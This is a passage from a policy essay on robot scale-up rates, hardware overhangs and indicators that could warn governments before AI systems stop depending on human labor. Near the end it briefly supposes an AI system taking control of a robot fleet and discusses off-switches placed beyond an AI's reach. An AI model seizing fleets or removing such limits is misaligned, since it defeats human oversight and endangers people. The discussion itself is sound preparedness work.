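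Forethought considers five months too short, because today's price covers only a small share of the factory's cost. If owners normally spread that cost over ten years but the robot population doubles every year, each robot has to cover ten times as much of it. This raises the estimate to one to two years, but saving the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one.

The robot's productivity matters even more than the factory. Under the cautious assumptions about speed and reliability, rather than Forethought's, the same humanoid does $25,000 worth of work a year and needs four years to earn back its price, if it lasts that long. Cheaper robots would earn back their price sooner. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes that costs fall by 20 percent each time production doubles, so a thousandfold increase in production would cut the price from $100,000 to about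 $10,000.

Forethought's appendix ends with a slightly longer estimate for the real world, "on the order of a few years". It cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which each doubled about every two years when demand was high. Forethought also expects growth to accelerate, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If the rate doubled after every three, a robot population that started at one doubling a year would complete the cautious case's 6.5 doublings in about 3.4 years instead of 6.5.

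### A buildout of several years

Binder's series on the industrial explosion reaches a similar doubling time by tracking what each industry needs from the others. Part 1 finds that an economy that made only what it needed for growth could double about once a year with current production methods. Robots are such a small part of the cost that even if robots and computing each cost ten times as much, the economy would double in just over two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that production methods better suited to machines would shorten the doubling time to four to eight months.

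But today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, so it would first have to change what it produces. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models that transition industry by industry, holding living standards constant. Machinery output could double within months. Electricity generation would be the slowest of the main industries to grow, taking about four years to double, including construction delays, and about two more to double again.

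In that model, the number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years, and power and raw materials limit growth more than robots do. An overhang could save at most a few years, because factories would soon make enough robots without it. The overhang would help keep existing power plants and data centers running, but it wouldn't supply the new power plants needed for further growth.

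The series assumes AI that can do any remote job. Binder expects that if such AI arrives in the mid-2030s, millions of robots may already be working in heavily automated factories. Growth could then be very fast, but it would continue from growth that was already fast.

One person who shared Forethought's interview with Binder commented that his analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That is a fair criticism of the growth rates, which are the fastest that known production methods allow. In a discussion of Part 1, another reader argued that advanced chips could become the main bottleneck. Binder doubted it because chips are a small share of all physical capital, but he hadn't studied them in detail. Robots would add to the demand for chips. At the rate π0.7 uses H100s, the 4 million controllable robots in the generous case would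 need about 6 million of them.

### Two very different timelines

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay its adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the necessary abilities exist.

Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Once someone has a robot with all the necessary human abilities, he expects another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired ones.

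In Lee's last step, the number of humanoids grows from 50,000 to 100 million in 10 to 20 years. That is 11 doublings, or one every 11 to 22 months, which is close to Forethought's growth rate. Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about when the number of truly capable and durable robots can start doubling. An overhang would bring that date forward only if the robots already installed were good enough, and Lee thinks they aren't.

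### When the gap would close abruptly

For now, the gap looks likely to close gradually. The cautious update covers about 1 percent of the labor, and even with the generous one, people would still do most repairs. Doing the work of the 1.2 million people needed for repair would take between about 450,000 and 1.9 million more humanoids, depending on their speed and reliability. Building that many would take one to four years at the current limit on reducers, assuming their bodies can do the work. Xinhua expects robots to enter factories "one workstation at a time". Aitu's general manager expects companies to test them on single processes until 2028 and to start coordinating them across several tasks between 2028 and 2030.

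The labor supply could still jump within a year if most factory arms proved easy to connect and their owners were willing to redirect them. The effect would be largest in the first months, before new robot factories could open. AI systems would still depend on people, though on fewer of them, because robots would take over work outside factories only gradually.

A sudden end to that dependence is more plausible later on. If companies follow the path Lee expects and automate 99 percent of the work at every mine, power plant and chip factory, they would still need 1 percent of the 20 million workers. That is 200,000 people, roughly the amount of labor the cautious update would supply today. If the robots already at those sites lacked only the software for the remaining tasks, an update of that size could remove the need for people almost everywhere at once. If the tasks required better hands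 or a different body, companies would have to build new machines and deliver them to every site, which would be slow.

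## How the choice of indicator changes the warning time

A government that wants time to prepare before AI stops depending on human labor could track deployed autonomy or controllable hardware. Deployed autonomy means robots that already do paid work by perceiving and deciding for themselves. Controllable hardware means machines that could take new software or live commands over a network. Deployed autonomy is the more obvious indicator and the easier one to interpret, but if a hardware overhang exists, this indicator may barely rise until the software arrives.

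Warning time is the interval between an indicator's alarm and the closing date, when AI systems stop needing human physical labor. The part that people can use is what remains after they have responded:

$$U = T_{\text{close}} - T_{\text{alarm}} - R$$

$R$ is the time a response takes, such as passing a law on updates to large robot fleets or installing power switches that only a person on site can operate. If $U$ is negative, the response comes too late.

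### Two alarms on one timeline

In a hypothetical future, scripted machines do 40 percent of the physical work that sustains AI, autonomous robots do 2 percent and people do 58 percent. On 1 January 2035 a company releases a much better robot controller. By 1 October autonomous robots do 60 percent of the work and people do none, so 1 October is the closing date.

Suppose the government set two alarms, and a response takes one year. The first goes off when deployed autonomy passes 10 percent, which happens in early May if the robots' share doubles at a steady rate. The second is based on the number of controllable machines, which passed the threshold in January 2032, three years before the release.

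| Indicator | Date of alarm | Warning time | Left after the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed autonomy, alarm at 10% | May 2035 | Just under 5 months | Minus 7 months |
| Deployed autonomy, alarm at 3% | February 2035 | 8 months | Minus 4 months |
| Controllable hardware | January 2032 | 45 months | 33 months |

Lowering the alarm threshold for deployed autonomy helps very little. The autonomous share doesn't move before the release, so no threshold above 2 percent can give more than nine months' warning. Slow statistics would make this worse, because IFR publishes its robot totals once a year and a nine-month change could begin and end between two editions.

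The example favors the hardware alarm because it assumes the overhang is real. If the robots had not existed in 2035, factories would have had to build them first. Deployed autonomy would then have risen over several years, and an alarm at 10 percent might have been early enough.

### Seven years of false alarm

An alarm based on a simple count of robots would have gone off too early. The world's robot population last doubled in about six years, so a threshold of 2.5 million factory arms would have been crossed around 2019. Seven years later there are more than five million, and AI systems still need people for almost everything outside the factory cell. No government would keep emergency measures in place that long. It would start ignoring the alarm or raise the threshold, and the count alone gives no basis for choosing five million over ten million.

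Growth rates can mislead too. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025. Extending that trend gives about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but they warn against relying on it because the starting numbers were tiny and most buyers wanted the machines for research or marketing. A warning indicator based on this growth would therefore partly measure marketing spending.

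Counting only controllable machines removes much of the problem. Under the cautious assumptions used earlier, it reduces the count from five million arms to 500,000. This count would also rise if technicians fitted cameras and network connections to existing arms, a change that a count of all arms would miss.

Even a count limited to machines that software can control may raise the alarm years too early. Tesla has sold millions of cars with cameras, onboard computers and over-the-air updates. Anyone who counted them as controllable hardware would have warned of driverless cars years ago, but customers' Teslas still need drivers. The count indicates how much labor a software advance could release, but the timing depends on progress in the software.

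The two kinds of measurement therefore justify different responses. A large stock of controllable machines is a good reason for cheap preparation, such as a register of big fleets and a tested way to disconnect them. More restrictive measures can wait until robot software also starts to improve quickly. Early preparation also shortens the response time $R$. If it cuts $R$ from twelve months to three, even the late alarm in May 2035 leaves almost two months.

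### Five measurements

Useful measurements would cover the machines, the software, the speed of updates and the people still needed. The thresholds for concern below are judgments, and real data would probably change them.

| Measurement | Who could make it | Worrying value |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable machines, by class | IFR, with extra survey questions; robot makers, from their update servers | Enough to do a tenth of the factory work or a tenth of the repairs that AI needs |
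| Gap between teleoperated and autonomous success on the same robot | Independent laboratories; companies that employ remote operators | 50 percentage points or more on repair tasks, and narrowing with each new model |
| Success on robots missing from the training data | Outside testers who choose the robots and tasks | 99% per step on ordinary cobots, including work with tools and cables |
| Days from a model's release to its use across a fleet | Fleet owners and robot makers; regulators, if they require reports | Under 30 days for a model that adds new tasks |
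| People still needed to sustain AI | Researchers with access to chipmakers, data centers and power companies | Under 100,000, or a tenfold fall within a few years |

**Controllable machines.** In the cautious estimate, an update to existing arms would cover about 6 percent of the factory work and an update to humanoids about 2 percent of the repairs, so neither reaches a tenth. But the share of arms that anyone can control is largely a guess. Engineers could estimate it to within about five percentage points by visiting 400 randomly chosen arms and trying to run a new controller on each. Surveys of published specifications are less reliable because the specifications can be wrong, as Tesla's apparently were for Hardware 3. Records from update servers can also include arms that send data but accept no commands.

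If a remote operator completes a repair in 90 percent of attempts and the robot's own controller in 30 percent, the teleoperation gap is 60 points, and better software could raise the controller's success rate by up to that much without any change to the robot. A gap near zero may mean that the controller has caught up with the operator or that the robot's body is too limited for either to succeed. Testers should therefore publish both success rates. They should also use the best remote-control equipment available, because poor equipment can make a capable robot look incapable and hide a large overhang, as the DexDirect trials showed.

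Dream-1 averaged 59 percent on unseen robots, well below the level that would be worrying, and Dream Labs tested mostly light work. Even in a fair test, a low score could be falsely reassuring, because an AI system might write separate software for each type of arm. The testers could allow for this by giving an AI engineer one day to adapt the software to each robot before measuring success.

**Days to reach a fleet.** Installing a model is quicker than getting useful work from it. A reader of Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* points out that "deployment" can mean a single demo, reliable use at one site or expansion to many, which take very different amounts of work. The count should run until the whole fleet is doing the new work reliably. If it ended at installation, fast bug fixes would make a fleet look readier for new work than it is. Past delays can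 make a fleet look less ready than it is, because they reflect how careful companies have been. A government in wartime could skip most of the testing, so the indicator should also include the shortest technically possible time.

Almost nobody is compiling these figures. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* finds that there is good technical work on robots, but that almost no one asks what that work implies for AI's self-sufficiency.

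### Counting the people AI still needs

Cotra most wants to measure how many people AI systems still need. In their conversation about self-sufficient AI, Cotra and Lee discuss what would change their minds over the next two or three years. Cotra proposes a detailed map of the AI production chain, showing how many machines, power plants and people it takes to sustain an AI population of millions. A researcher could start by finding out how much of the physical work at the chipmaker TSMC is already automated, then do the same for power production. The map would show how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and Cotra would track how quickly the number of people still needed shrinks.

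The interviewer, Clara Collier, says it is hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. A chip factory needs ore, the mine needs trucks, and the truck drivers need food. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* uses US input-output tables to model a self-copying economy. Researchers could use the same tables to trace these links and make a first estimate of how many workers AI depends on today.

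That estimate would be too high, because a factory can employ people it could run without. A factory with 2,000 workers might need only 50 to keep going for a month. Finding the smaller number would take drills in which the staff stand by and step in only when a machine stops. A one-month drill would still miss failures that happen every few years.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point when machines could first keep a sector producing without any people, however slowly. Agriculture is nowhere near this, since tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle if nobody could work on a farm. Cotra explains that even the people closest to the work might miss this point, because no company would hand its operations to machines as soon as they could barely run them, so nobody would observe the change directly.

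The number of people still needed is also a late indicator. In the invented timeline, people do 58 percent of the work right up to the release. Cotra's map could give earlier notice if it recorded why each remaining job needs a person. If a thousand sites lack suitable robots, the end of AI's dependence on people is much further off than if those sites already have the robots and lack only the software.

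Cotra thinks that once AI systems do AI research better without people, adequacy in AI production will mainly require putting AI in enough places and manufacturing enough actuators, the motors and other moving parts it would control. If she is right, a count of controllable machines measures one of the last obstacles to adequacy.

### Humanoids as a canary

Lee would watch humanoid robots, which he calls "a canary in the coal mine". He expects companies to keep pairing specialized robots with a few people. If robotics advances quickly but factories make few humanoids, he will take that as a sign that people remain essential. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids would change his mind, even if the robots were mediocre. If companies can put humanoids to work in a growing share of jobs, he thinks that share could reach 100 percent after a decade or so.

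Humanoid robot shipments are rising quickly, which looks like a warning sign by that standard, but few of the robots are taking over jobs yet. Lee also wants to know how much they cost and how easily owners can repair them, but there is very little public data on repairs.

Cotra wants to graph two trends, the quality of robot hands and the rate of humanoid production. She would also follow general-purpose robot software like that demonstrated by Google DeepMind, which lets robots cope with small disturbances around them. If progress in this software stopped completely, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to come later. Results from π0.7 and Dream-1 suggest that the software is still improving.

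Cotra and Lee disagree about specialized robots. Cotra thinks such robots could greatly reduce the number of people AI needs, even if the last tasks require humanoids or something more exotic. Lee's indicator would not capture most of that reduction. It could also come late if people count only the humanoids at work, because a software update might make many idle ones useful at once. Counting the idle ones too, and testing what remote operators can do with them, would make the indicator more sensitive.

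### How quickly software can use up the warning

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

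At that rate, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year. A yearly survey could still describe the stock of robot arms fairly well when it came out, but any software results in it would be badly out of date.

Forecasts have become outdated even faster. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, though that estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) then called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Her January guess may have been better than she thought in March, since it is close to METR's November figure of 27 hours, although METR measured that figure on different tasks.

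The speed of this trend is easier to establish than its exact level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a timing error of a little over four months. Such an error is tolerable for a warning that comes three years ahead, but it is almost half the length of a nine-month transition.

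Equal steps on METR's scale also aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Extending the trend to a future date therefore requires more assumptions than the smooth curve suggests.

### Computer tasks are a poor guide to robots

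METR's measurements cover computer work, mostly software. Even within computer work, progress is less impressive on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise finds the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

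Data from inside AI companies suggest an even larger difference. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own real work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolation gives a task length of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam is criticizing the extrapolation, not METR's direct measurements, but the comparison is a strong reason not to use benchmark trends to predict when ordinary work will change.

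A camera or an electrical test can often check whether a robot has put a plug in its socket, but each attempt takes a real robot several seconds and can damage the socket. A model can try thousands of programs without breaking anything, so there is no good reason to assume that robot skills also double every 3.6 months.

The trend is more relevant to the engineering that prepares robots for new work. Writing the program that connects an old arm to a new controller and calibrating the arm's cameras from test images are both computer tasks. A job that takes an integrator a 40-hour week is only a little longer than METR's 27 hours. But part of that job is physical, and a model that succeeds half the time is far too unreliable to work on a production line unsupervised.

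Robot software could also improve faster than it has in the past. According to *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, the largest models for robot manipulation train on about 1 percent of the computing power that the leading models in other fields use. A lack of data seems to be the constraint. If better simulations removed that constraint, a company could use a hundred times more computing power for training on existing chips, and earlier robot results would give little warning of the jump.

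### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public tests can also start too late. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, and because METR has limited capacity, it measures some well after their release and others not at all. Suppose the company in the invented timeline had finished its controller in July 2034 and spent six months using it to run its own robots. Anyone relying on tests of public models would have lost those six months of warning. The hardware alarm would still have gone off on the same date, because suppliers, factories and customers all know about the robots.

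Access to a company's internal work helps assessors, but outsiders may learn only the conclusion. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the central finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

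That one assessment brought a prominent forecast forward by a year or more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Before METR's assessment, the member of their group who expected this soonest gave it a 50 percent chance before 2029. Days afterwards, the whole group expected it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down.

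Faster AI research would shorten the warning time for robots only if the gains carry over to physical work. Cotra expects them to. According to 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*, she thinks AI will outperform the best experts at every remote computer task by the early 2030s, and that physical automation could follow within a year or two. Reaching expert level on remote tasks would then itself be a warning, but if the response took a year, between zero and twelve months would remain before physical automation.

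### Whether slow deployment preserves the warning

Many researchers think the nine-month climb in the invented timeline is far too fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, and that many steps separate a new capability from its deployment. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to adapt. Each step gives people a chance to intervene, so on this view even very rapid progress in the laboratory would leave time to act.

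In the same essay on technology time scales, Brooks argues that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, even when the machines to run it already exist. Computer science students all knew about the Linux operating system within about five years of its launch in 1991, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Hardware takes even longer. Brooks first saw a talk about a self-driving car on a German freeway in 1987, and Waymo's licensed fleet in San Francisco is still only about 4,000 vehicles.

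The late alarm can work even if deployment takes much less than 20 years. In the invented timeline, deployed autonomy passes 10 percent just under halfway through its climb from 2 to 60 percent. If the climb took three years instead of nine months, the alarm would leave 19 months, seven more than a one-year response needs. A climb of about 23 months would leave just enough time for that response.

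Most past technologies took much longer than that, but Brooks's examples don't all measure the same delay. Much of the time between 1987 and today's Waymo went into making the software work, whereas an alarm that waits for deployment depends on the delay after the software works. On this later delay, Cotra reasonably answers that the AI industry has few consumer-facing regulations and already automates its own work as aggressively as it can. If a supplier is slow to automate, an AI company can take over that part of the production chain.

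How robots learn is a better argument for gradual change. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* attributes much of the delay in self-driving to the need for field trials, which supply the data for the next version of the software. If robot controllers also need data from robots at work, deployed autonomy has to rise before the software gets good, instead of staying at 2 percent until a sudden release. Data can also come from remote operators, simulations and people wearing cameras. The flat line in the invented timeline is plausible only if those sources provide enough.

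The usual delays don't bind everyone either, least of all a government at war or an AI system that has taken control of a fleet. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI should lie outside the AI systems, where an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. A power switch on the factory wall is one such limit, but someone has to install it in advance, so this answer also depends on early warning. The two researchers are turning HAL, a project that tests AI agents, into a system that would flag when agents cross thresholds for major real-world effects. They consider crossing those thresholds necessary for such effects but not always sufficient.

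How much protection slow deployment gives depends partly on how many controllable machines already exist. If few suitable robots exist when the software arrives, companies have to build more, and new factories take at least six months to open. No government order or advanced AI can eliminate that wait. If suitable robots are already at most of the sites that matter, the remaining delays are mostly tests, contracts and permits, and whoever controls the fleet may be able to ignore them.
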